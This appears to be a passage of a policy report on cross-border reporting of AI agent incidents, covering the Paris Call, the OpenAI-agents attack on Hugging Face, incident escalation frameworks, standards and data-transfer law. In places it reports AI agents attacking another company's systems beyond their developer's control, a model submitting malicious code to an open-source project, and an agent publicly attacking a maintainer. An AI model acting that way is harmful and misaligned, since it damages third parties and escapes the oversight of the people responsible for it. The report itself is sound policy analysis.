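Joining FIRST does not oblige a team to report incidents. The EU's NIS2 directive requires a national authority or incident response team to inform other affected member states of a significant incident without undue delay, particularly when it concerns two or more member states. This is the closest existing equivalent to a cross-border duty to report AI agent incidents, but it covers only those that count as cybersecurity incidents and applies only within the EU.

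This system works well for a stolen token, because the German team could send Singapore the network addresses the thief used, and the operator could search its log for them. The agent's own mistake leaves no such signs. The useful warning would be that a certain model treats different orders as duplicates when given a certain kind of list, and emergency teams have no established format for sharing that.

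### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signers commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and call rapid alert systems essential for preventing risks from spreading (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

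The signers "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and other important warning signs of serious harm. Companies and governments could share this information among themselves or with each other. The signers will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it could cover. They do not set a deadline for sending alerts or name an office to receive them.

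The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signers six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society groups. Others can still join. The list changed within a day. The Dutch version of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies.

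China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The United States did not sign either, although its Treasury Secretary took part in the discussion. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked effective enforcement. Germany and Singapore are on neither list, so none of the three governments in the medicine case has promised even to explore an alert system. The US model company might have signed on its own behalf.

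Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He said greater openness about serious incidents and near-misses would help countries learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the UN Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and that companies must also answer for what they build (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

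A Secretary-General can propose such a framework, but it would need the agreement of states. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so a successor would have to lead most of the work. The appeal does include a request for information on near-misses, which most national laws do not cover.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested how quickly news of an incident travels under fairly easy conditions. Both companies are American, as Sherman (2026) notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. Both had security staff and a reason to cooperate.

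| Date in 2026 | Who learned or disclosed what | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | OpenAI's agents begin the attack | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent whose owner it does not know | Its website, and a report to law enforcement |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents | Direct contact with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible | Its website |
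| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed reconstruction | Its website |
| 5 August | OpenAI presents its own timeline | A security conference |
| 26 August | METR publishes an independent investigation | Its website |

For five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, the public did not know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI discovered its part almost by chance. An internal investigation found credentials that needed to be revoked, and when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, it learned that Hugging Face already had, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. No authority or alert system had connected OpenAI to the attack.

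At first, it was unclear whether even the US government had received official notice. On 23 July, The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. The White House's cyber office and OpenAI had not answered similar questions. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not say which agencies. A foreign authority with no private contact at either company would have had to rely on the companies' websites and the news.

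In its public account, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report, and outside experts pressed for details sooner. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied on 24 July that it would publish what it had learned once its review was complete, but gave no date. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal prototype it never intended to release. A foreign regulator that monitored only the AI products in its own market would have had no reason to know this model existed.

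METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) checks part of OpenAI's account. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, as well as the messages the agents had exchanged. OpenAI twice invited them back and supplied broader data after they pointed out gaps.

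OpenAI also chose the investigation's period, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR states that, apart from the cases it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about 400,000 dollars.

The investigation did not cover how OpenAI conducted its own inquiry, so METR can say what the agents were doing on 11 July but not when people at OpenAI first noticed something wrong. The public has only OpenAI's account of that. An authority would need to know when a company discovered an incident to judge whether it reported on time, because most deadlines run from that moment.

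Notice can take far longer when an incident crosses a border, as the 84-day delay before Services Australia heard about OpenAI's agent suggests.

### A British test of an American model

In July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute was running the agent itself, so unlike Hugging Face and OpenAI, it did not have to work out whose agent was responsible.

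The incident involved a British public body, a US company and a software project that belonged to neither. The institute and Anthropic each published an account in October, about three months later. Having both accounts is useful because the institute knew how it had set up the test and Anthropic knew more about the model. But both organisations had an interest in how the incident looked, and neither was an outside investigator, as METR was at OpenAI.

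In such a case, the project's maintainers and users need a warning most. They may live in dozens of countries and have no company supporting them. A report from one national authority to another would reach them late, if at all, so whoever runs the agent should contact the project directly and tell authorities at the same time.

This case also shows a weakness in rules that make a company report to its government. A government body ran the agent, so it would have been reporting on itself. Air accident investigators deal with similar conflicts of interest by being independent of airlines and their regulators.

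### Which events should always cross a border

Governments that share incident information need to decide which events matter abroad. Public health has a binding system for this, the International Health Regulations, which cover nearly every country. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new types of human influenza, even if only one person is ill. For other events, it considers four questions:

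- Could the event have a serious effect on public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Could it spread to other countries?
- Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The WHO can also ask the government concerned to confirm news stories and other unofficial reports. The OECD's monitor collects news stories too, but the OECD has no comparable right to an answer.

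Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, adapted this idea to AI. Escalation here means passing an incident up to the international level. Their framework asks the following questions in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude the area, as it often does with military uses?
3. Did a model help someone with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these calls for immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has suffered harm.
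4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? If so, assessors treat them as a group.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Did a near-miss reveal a fault that other systems or countries may share?

The framework is used to decide whether to escalate an incident, alert other countries, or take no international action. When the researchers applied it to ten documented incidents, the result was escalation for five, an alert for two and no international action for three. It worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, but less reliably for harm that builds up from many small events and for near-misses with no visible consequences.

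One of the two alerts concerned a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its contribution. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or model. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin was among the discarded incidents because investigators had not confirmed that AI played a part. This shows the drawback of making AI's involvement the first test, since an authority may have to decide whether to warn others before it knows whether AI was involved.

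Gomez and colleagues chose ten cases and made judgements that other assessors might not share, so their results are better evidence of where such rules fail than of how often they fail. They also note that an AI developer is often the only one who can see a danger before it causes harm, and has the least incentive to report it.

Health authorities have an advantage because a laboratory in any country can confirm smallpox. Hugging Face could tell on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but not that a developer had lost control of the agent, since the agent might have been following a criminal's orders. Only OpenAI could establish the loss of control, which it did on 20 July. A list of always-notify events for AI would therefore work better if it included events a victim can see, such as an attack that an AI agent appears to carry out by itself, as well as events only the developer can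 confirm.

The fourth question would be the most useful in the medicine case. One patient's injury in Germany might not justify international action. A pattern of the same model misreading order lists for suppliers in five countries would justify it, but each national authority might see only one case. The US model company or an international body would have to connect the cases. There is a precedent in finance, where EU rules already require banks to combine computer incidents that share a root cause when judging their severity.

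Other fields already have rules on which countries to notify. Under a 1986 convention that followed the Chernobyl disaster, a country must notify others that could be affected by a nuclear accident, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. In aviation, the country where an accident happens notifies the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the airline's home country, all of which can take part in the investigation. For an AI agent, the equivalents might be the countries of the deployer, the model's developer and the tool server's operator. Germany would then have to notify the United States and Singapore about the cancelled orders, and each could help obtain records held by a company in its territory.

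These systems depend on treaties that took years to negotiate, and governments do not always comply. Some have delayed reports of disease outbreaks for fear of trade and travel restrictions. A country with a large AI industry could have a similar reason not to report its companies' failures.

### Confidential sharing and public disclosure

Companies are more likely to share information early and candidly if it stays confidential. METR acknowledges that a critical report could discourage developers from inviting outside researchers in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. A company deciding whether to volunteer information about its own failure probably feels this pressure more strongly than an independent investigator does.

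Early information is also often wrong. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its published account of how long the attack had lasted and which datasets it had affected. On 30 July it corrected what it had said about outside parties. In a confidential exchange, such errors do less damage to people who turn out not to have been involved. Publishing details of an unrepaired weakness could also help attackers.

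Confidential reporting still carries security risks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that reports on agents could leak and that attackers could target the reporting system itself. An international database of unrepaired weaknesses would attract attackers and would be harder to protect as more countries gained access.

Public disclosure reaches people who belong to no network, such as a hospital, the volunteers behind an open-source project, and officials in countries without an AI institute. It also lets outsiders check a company's claims. ITPro reports in *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and for details that others in the industry could study. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues for mandatory reports to government on the grounds that officials know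 much less than companies about AI and its risks, and that companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events.

The two approaches conflict less if the information comes out in stages. A short public notice within days could give the dates, the kind of system, who may be at risk, whom to contact and what is still unknown. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July came close to this. Affected organisations and emergency teams could receive technical details in confidence, and a full account could follow once developers had fixed the weaknesses. METR has proposed something similar for investigations, according to The Decoder. A full inquiry into why an agent misbehaved could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts much sooner.

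In the medicine case, the supplier could publish a first notice on the Friday it finds the cancellations in its log, before it knows whether the model, the duplicate checker or the server was at fault. Another hospital could then check its orders that afternoon, and the Singapore operator would know which day's records to keep.

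## Where national rules and standards do not fit together

Readers in Singapore and the United States would interpret the German supplier's notice about the cancelled orders by their own rules and terms. Some of those rules are binding on companies and others are only advisory, and they define "agent" differently.

### What counts as an agent, and what the law looks at

Nannini and colleagues found no internationally agreed definition of an agent. "Autonomous agent", "agentic system" and "AI system with tool use" mean different things in different countries and standards. The World Internet Conference counts any AI system as an agent if it can plan a task and carry it out with tools, largely without human help. The supplier's duplicate checker arguably fits this definition, since it fetches orders, compares them and returns a list. It fails the AI Agent Index's stricter test because it can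 read orders but not change them. A supplier that applied the stricter test would leave the checker out of its registry of agents, even though the checker's list determined which orders to cancel.

EU law classifies an agent by its use, whereas protocols such as MCP treat all uses alike. A language model that calls tools is subject to the full set of high-risk duties if it screens job applicants, but only to transparency duties if it summarises meeting notes. A tool server receives the same call to cancel an order whether the goods are toys or medicines, so the Singapore operator cannot tell from the protocol what duties its customer has. Companies that sell general agent platforms have a similar problem because they cannot predict what customers will do. According to Nannini and colleagues, these companies can either exclude sensitive uses by contract and by technical means, or build for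 the strictest duties that any foreseeable use would trigger.

The AI Act also assumes that a provider can assess a finished product, but an agent can discover new tool servers while it runs. An agent that chooses among *k* tools at each of *n* steps can take up to *kⁿ* paths. Ten tools and six steps give a million paths, and an eleventh tool raises the number to 1,771,561, which is more than any provider can test. The Act also requires written agreements with suppliers of tools, but a provider can't sign one with the supplier of a server that the agent hasn't found yet.

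### Binding, voluntary and contested rules

A coding agent sold as installable software falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected hardware and software. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Act's duty to report vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026, and its full product requirements follow on 11 December 2027. In the United States, by contrast, NIST's agent guidance is voluntary. A company that sells in both markets will probably run one process that satisfies the EU.

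Two binding laws can be harder to reconcile. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent meeting the AI Act's transparency requirements may still violate China's compulsory labelling rules for AI-generated content, in force since September 2025. A company could probably add both kinds of label, so this looks more like extra work than a contradiction.

US states and the federal government also disagree. California's SB 53 is binding, while the federal incident practices of October 2026 are voluntary but cover much less serious events. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law; that takes Congress or a court. The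 US model company therefore has to plan for state duties that the federal government may try to remove.

### When the law arrives before its standards

The EU set August 2026 as the start of its high-risk duties before anyone had written the standards that explain how to meet them. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the European standards bodies asked a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The Commission pressed the committee again in November (CEN-CENELEC, *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*). The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), still went out for enquiry only in May 2026. Under the original timetable, companies would have had about three months to prepare, using a text that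 could still change.

The EU postponed the duties instead. In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it acknowledged that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Providers of high-risk AI have more than a year to apply EN 18286 before the first duties begin in December 2027. The standard sets out the quality management system they need under Article 17 of the AI Act, including procedures for design, documentation and monitoring after sale. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first published standard in support of the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews the substance of such standards before citing them. Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October.

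CEN plans to publish the logging standard at the end of May 2027. If the Commission needs three months for this standard too, companies will have only about three months to use it with a presumption of compliance, though this estimate is based on a single case.

In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues predicted a "standards-free zone" from mid-2026 to late 2027, when companies would have to obey both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act without finished standards for either. The postponement has removed most of this problem for high-risk AI, but not for vulnerability reports under the Cyber Resilience Act.

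### Two tracks for the same agent

A company that sells agents in Europe and elsewhere has to follow two sets of standards. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the European set in response to M/613, the Commission's formal request for standards to support the AI Act. The international set comes mainly from SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. JTC 21 can adopt an international standard, but M/613 requires the text to be compatible with the AI Act's aims and definitions. Following the adopted standard brings no presumption of compliance until the Commission cites it.

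| Subject | European standard | International standard |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | EN 18286, cited in October 2026 | ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023; auditors can certify companies against it |
| Risks and effects on people | prEN 18228, at enquiry from May 2026 | ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025; guidance |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282, still a draft in July 2026 | ISO/IEC 27090, final draft in March 2026; guidance |
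| Human oversight | Planned under M/613 | ISO/IEC 42105, draft vote from November 2025; guidance |

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's objectives, while the AI Act addresses risks to the health, safety and rights of people outside the organisation. Suppose the hospital accounts for 1% of the supplier's sales and the contract limits damages. A manager who considered only the supplier's objectives might rate a wrongful cancellation as a minor risk, but under EN 18286 the patient's possible injury would matter regardless of sales.

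Nannini and colleagues conclude that an annex to ISO/IEC 42001 could not close this gap by itself. The contrast is slightly overstated, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess effects on individuals and society. But it leaves companies more freedom to decide how much those effects count.

The same paper finds no published mapping between the two tracks. Its clearest example is cybersecurity, where prEN 18282, ISO/IEC 27090 and a baseline from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, cover overlapping ground. Different committees wrote the three documents for different legal purposes. A provider that uses more than one must work out for itself which requirements match, and no authority confirms the result. No published mapping connects prEN 18282 to the general product standards for the Cyber Resilience Act either.

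Work on management systems has progressed somewhat since April. In a July webinar, BSI (2026), the UK's national standards body, compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. It found that neither standard matches Article 17 as written. For example, neither covers a strategy for regulatory compliance that includes conformity assessment. BSI sells certification, so it benefits if companies conclude that their existing certificates are not enough.

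JTC 21 is preparing a technical report on how its standards relate to one another and to the AI Act. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the report will contain no requirements or guidance and give no presumption of compliance. It could help a newcomer find the right European standard, but its stated scope does not include mapping European standards to international ones.

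### Who is writing standards for agents

Several other bodies have projects on agents or on AI security more generally.

| Body | Project | Scope | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Second amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 | AI terms, probably including "agent" | Registered in October 2025 |
| ETSI | EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI models and systems | Published |
| IETF | WIMSE and Web Bot Auth working groups | Identity of programs across systems; signed requests from automated visitors to websites | In development |
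| ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications | Recommendation on agents built on large models | Requirements and evaluation methods | Published |
| Ecma International, an industry standards body | Natural Language Interaction Protocol | Messages between agents, with security profiles | Approved in December 2025 |
| China's national AI standards committee | Series on connecting agents | Architecture, identity, discovery and tool calls | Opened in 2025 |

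Europe may adopt the international definition of an AI agent. Nannini and colleagues expect a revision of ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, to define agents. ISS's *ISO/IEC 22989:2022/AWI Amd 2* records a second amendment as a new project on 26 October 2025 but does not give its subject. DIN's *Information technology* lists both the international committee SC 42 and the European committee JTC 21 as responsible for the amendment.

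Elsewhere, the standards bodies' work overlaps. Ecma's protocol, the Chinese series and Google's A2A all cover communication between agents. The Chinese series also covers identity, which the IETF and the OpenID Foundation are working on too. Otsuka and colleagues graded ten standards and guidance documents on agent identity and rated only WIMSE and SPIFFE, which they treated as one entry, as ready for production. None of the ten covered an agent's identity from first registration to final withdrawal.

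There are also gaps between standards projects. ETSI is writing security standards for browsers and other products under the Cyber Resilience Act, but Nannini and colleagues note that ETSI excluded browsers with AI agents from the browser standard. The maker of such a browser has to rely on general standards for ordinary products.

### Mapping one set of requirements to another

A mapping, or crosswalk, is a table that shows which requirement in one document corresponds to which in another. It has to state the direction of each match, not just mark two rules as "related", because complying with one doesn't always mean complying with the other. If one customer requires a supplier to keep logs for twelve months and another requires six, meeting the first requirement also meets the second, but not the reverse. In general, if *A* is the set of practices that satisfy one rule and *B* the set that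 satisfy another, complying with the first guarantees compliance with the second only if *A* ⊆ *B*.

Governments have made such tables before. In October 2023, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and NIST published a crosswalk between Singapore's AI testing framework, AI Verify, and NIST's framework for managing AI risks.

With a good crosswalk, the German supplier could write one set of controls for its agents and show customers in three countries which of their requirements each control meets. This would spare the supplier much legal and technical research. But the crosswalk would go out of date whenever either document changed, and it would not oblige the Singapore operator to do anything. A court could also disagree with it unless the law gave it some standing.

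### Sharing a reporting form

The OECD's 29 criteria for incident reports could serve as a shared form. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a similar idea for EU laws, a single entry point where companies could file the incident reports that several cybersecurity and data protection laws require.

With a common form, a supplier reporting a stolen token and a leak of personal data could describe the event once, and authorities could compare its answers with reports from elsewhere. But each law would keep its own triggers and deadlines, so the supplier would still have to work out which applied. The agent's own mistake would also go unreported if no law required a report.

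### Recognising each other's audits

Under mutual recognition, a company has a product checked once and another country's authorities accept the result. Germany and Singapore already do this for smart consumer devices such as cameras and speakers. Their cyber security agencies agreed in October 2022 to recognise each other's security labels.

There may be few audits of agents to recognise. Nannini and colleagues expect the vast majority of providers of Annex III systems to assess their own compliance, because the AI Act requires an outside assessor only for the biometric systems in that category. How accreditation bodies will treat EN 18286 is also unsettled. The standard sets requirements for a product through a company's management system, but these bodies approve auditors separately for products and for management systems.

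The supplier's ordering agent is almost certainly not high-risk, so it needs no EU audit. Recognition would help more if the Singapore operator had its server audited at home and German customers accepted the certificate. The supplier would then know that a qualified person had examined the operator's access controls and logs, but not whether the operator had changed the program behind the tool a week later.

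A law can also accept compliance with another law. According to the preamble to the amendments, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's where the two overlap. California's SB 53 lets the state designate federal rules or guidance with equivalent reporting standards, which developers can then follow instead. This one-way recognition needs no treaty, but it works only where legislators consider the other law strict enough.

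### Turning an industry protocol into a formal standard

An industry group can submit a finished specification to ISO and IEC, whose national members vote on whether to adopt it without first writing their own. SPDX, a format for listing software components, became ISO/IEC 5962 this way in 2021. The Linux Foundation hosts both SPDX and the Agentic AI Foundation, the home of MCP, so the people involved with MCP have a precedent within the same organization.

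A formal version of MCP would give the supplier a fixed text to cite in its contract with the Singapore operator, and legislators in both countries could also refer to it. But if ISO and IEC had adopted the July 2026 revision unchanged, authorization would still be optional and audit logs would still have no common format. The formal text would also soon be out of date, since MCP's maintainers plan another release for March 2027.

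### Whether to agree on standards now

Those who favour early standards can point to systems that already do not work together. Otsuka and colleagues found that vendors issue agent credentials in incompatible formats, with different authorities vouching for them and different delegation rules. Every company that builds on one of these formats makes a later change more expensive. CEN-CENELEC argues that harmonised standards create legal certainty and turn regulation into practices engineers can use. The World Internet Conference wants countries to coordinate their safety evaluations so that the results are comparable.

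There are also good reasons to wait. If Otsuka and colleagues are right that agent identity needs a new design, an early standard could lock in the wrong design. Nannini and colleagues point out that nobody has published a tested way to measure human oversight of several cooperating agents, so a standard on it would contain requirements that no one could verify. They also expect the first standards under M/613 to set precedents that will be hard to reverse in later revisions. They propose pursuing research, standards work and changes to the law at the same time.

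MCP's short history supports the case for caution. A standard based on its March 2025 rules would probably have relied on dynamic client registration, which the maintainers deprecated sixteen months later.

Bengio and colleagues note that shared standards are easier to reach where interoperable tools already exist. Standards bodies could start with a common format for tool calls and trace identifiers, where a mistake in a field name would be easy to correct because software can translate one name into another. A mistaken rule on how one agent should supervise another, however, could shape products for years.

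### Who gains from an early standard

An early standard can favour the company that wrote the original design, because its products already conform and its competitors have to adapt. Critics often raised this objection to Office Open XML, the document format that Microsoft submitted to Ecma and Ecma passed on to ISO and IEC. The text, about 6,000 pages long, failed its first international vote in 2007 and passed in 2008 after revisions. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the process unsuccessfully.

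Anthropic would probably gain less from a formal MCP standard than Microsoft did from its format, because a foundation now hosts the protocol and competitors such as OpenAI and Google already support it. Still, companies with staff among the maintainers would know the standard's text best and could influence the next version.

People outside the standards committees find it hard to check who influences a draft. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. In a case before the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the complainant had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules of CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21.

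Small firms have reasons to want standards early. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, with particular attention to start-ups and smaller companies, and calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the AI Act. A large company can pay lawyers to show that its own method satisfies the law, but a firm of twenty people would rather follow a standard that the Commission has approved.

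Standards also cost small firms money. According to its catalogue entry, even the draft of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) must be bought, and an agent provider may need several such documents. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. Helping to write standards costs far more than buying them, since an expert may have to attend meetings for years, and a start-up can seldom spare its best engineer for that long.

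The EU has tried to reduce these costs. Its July amendments extend a simplified quality management system from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones. They also call on the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product-safety law together. Neither measure gives small firms more say over the draft standards.

Countries without a seat on an ISO/IEC committee can vote on a draft international standard, but their votes do not count towards the required two-thirds majority of participating members. By the time they vote, the experts have already made most of the design choices. The IETF publishes its drafts for free and lets anyone comment, but a country needs engineers with time to follow the discussion.

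The World Internet Conference recommends cooperation to make evaluation tools and standard methods available to more countries. This would help those countries apply standards, though not necessarily write them. Singapore has gained influence despite its size by writing its own agent framework early and holding conferences where US, Chinese and European experts work on common texts. Few small countries have government agencies with the staff and money to do the same.

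## Legal limits on sending logs and incident reports abroad

Even if Germany, Singapore and the United States agreed on one log format and one reporting form, the German supplier might not be allowed to send its records abroad. An agent's log can contain names, prices and passwords as well as evidence. The main laws on data transfers do not mention AI agents or their logs, so companies have to work out how the general rules apply.

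### What one log entry gives away

A full entry for one cancelled order, including the text the model read, might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Sample content | Why it is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Employee 0417 | Personal data, because the supplier can look up the name |
| Prompt | "Clear this week's duplicates", then an order list with the note "for Ms K., ward 3, treatment Thursday" | Personal data about a patient's health |
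| Tool arguments | Order 88213, 40 vials at 212 euros each | Trade secret: the price a hospital pays |
| Request header | The complete access token | Credential for the supplier's account on the server |
| Result | "Confirmed. Approval check skipped: empty field" | Unrepaired weakness: an attacker could leave the same field empty |

A serial number can replace the token, but free text is harder to clean because a name can appear anywhere in it. A filter that blanks a "patient" field would miss Ms K.'s name in the delivery note. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that someone could hide confidential data inside a harmless-looking report, and that longer reports leave more room to hide it.

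Removing every name from the log would lift most privacy restrictions but not the other legal limits. Under EU law, for example, a price list counts as a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If the supplier sent its log to Singapore without a confidentiality agreement, it could lose the right to stop a competitor from using the prices in it.

### How EU law treats a transfer

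The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, protects information about identifiable people. It applies to the employee's number and the note about Ms K., but not to the price of a vial. The transfer rules, in CNPD's *Chapter V* (the CNPD is Luxembourg's data protection authority), allow a company to send personal data outside the European Economic Area only on one of these grounds:

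1. The European Commission has decided that the destination protects personal data adequately. Data can then flow there as if it were staying in the EU, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations* explains.
2. The company has put safeguards in place. Most organisations use standard contractual clauses, a model contract that the Commission has approved and the foreign recipient signs. A corporate group can instead adopt binding corporate rules, which a data protection authority must approve.
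3. An exception fits the particular case. For example, the transfer may be necessary for a legal claim, for an important public interest, or to protect the vital interests of someone who is unable to consent.

As a last resort, a company can make a one-off transfer of data about a limited number of people for a compelling reason of its own, but it must tell the data protection authority and the people concerned.

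The Commission's decision on the United States covers only companies certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, according to *C5-Testat / § 393 SGB V Cloud-Einsatz im Gesundheitswesen* (2026), an information sheet from the German medical technology association BVMed. Its January list of countries with an adequacy decision does not include Singapore, so the supplier would normally need standard clauses with the Singapore operator. Since a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the supplier must also check that Singapore's law would not prevent the operator from complying with them.

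The GDPR separately requires data minimisation: a company may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. The Singapore operator needs the order number and the time to find out what the server did with order 88213, but not the identity of the person waiting for the medicine. The supplier therefore could not send the whole log, even with signed clauses.

The exception for legal claims would help if the supplier sued the operator in Singapore and needed to present certain entries. It would not justify copying every log to Singapore in case of a future dispute. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, ruled that out in its 2018 guidelines.

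### Three flows with different rules

Different legal rules apply to an agent's tool call, a company's transfer of logs and an authority's report, even when all three contain the same order number.

| Flow | GDPR | China's data laws | US rule on bulk sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tool call | Usually needs an adequacy decision or standard clauses | Often free if it contains no "important data" and details of few people | Relevant mainly if large amounts of data on Americans reach certain countries |
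| Company sends logs to an affiliate or supplier | Same grounds, but a new purpose and usually more data | Same export limits; approval needed if a foreign enforcement authority receives the data | Exempts routine business within a corporate group |
| Authority sends a report to a foreign authority | Binding agreement, approved arrangement or recognised public interest | Treaties, or equality and reciprocity | Exempts official US government activities |

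The supplier can sign standard clauses with the Singapore operator once and rely on them for every later order, but an agent that finds a new tool server has no such contract. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that an agent may have to verify that another system complies with the GDPR before sharing personal data with it. They say it is an open question how to do this, legally and technically.

A company that sends a week of logs after an incident usually discloses more than the original calls did, including details of people whose orders went through correctly. The GDPR makes no general exception for companies in the same group. According to Thomas Helbing's *Transfers to Third Countries (Data Export)*, whether sharing data counts as a transfer depends on whether the recipient is a separate legal entity. Staff at a Singapore branch that was legally part of the German supplier could read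 the log without a transfer, but the supplier would need a legal ground to send the same file to a separate subsidiary in the same building.

A German authority using its public powers has fewer options than a company for sending personal data abroad. It cannot rely on the consent of the people concerned or on its own compelling interests. It can use a legally binding agreement with the foreign authority, or a less formal arrangement that gives people enforceable rights and has the data protection authority's approval. It can also rely on an important public interest if EU or German law recognises that interest. Police transfers follow a separate EU directive.

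A Singapore authority might also send an order directly to the supplier. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, EU countries may recognise or enforce such an order only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The supplier may still send the data if another ground in Chapter V applies.

### China's bar on foreign authorities

China's rules reach further because they cover more than personal data. DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form", which would include the supplier's prices and the faulty approval check. Under Article 36, nobody in China may give data stored in mainland China to a foreign justice or law enforcement institution without approval from the Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law repeats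 the ban for personal data, and Transnational Litigation Blog's *Applying China's Personal Information Protection Law to U.S. Discovery Requests* describes its wording as categorical.

The ban also appears to cover voluntary reports. According to the Chinese law firm Global Law Office (2021), early drafts of the Data Security Law covered only data that a foreign authority had requested, but the final text dropped this condition. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) notes that the law does not specify which authority gives approval.

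A company that breaks Article 36 can be fined up to one million yuan, or up to five million (about 700,000 US dollars) if the consequences are serious. Fines under the Personal Information Protection Law can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, according to PCPD, Hong Kong's privacy regulator.

These rules could conflict with European reporting deadlines. Suppose a Chinese company offers an advanced model in the EU and keeps its logs in Shanghai. After a serious incident, it may have two to 15 days to report to the EU's AI Office, while Article 36 sets no deadline for Chinese approval. The company could argue that Article 36 does not apply because the AI Office is a product regulator, not a law enforcement institution, but the office's power to seek fines weakens that argument. No published ruling appears to settle this question, or whether a newly written summary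 counts as data "stored" in China.

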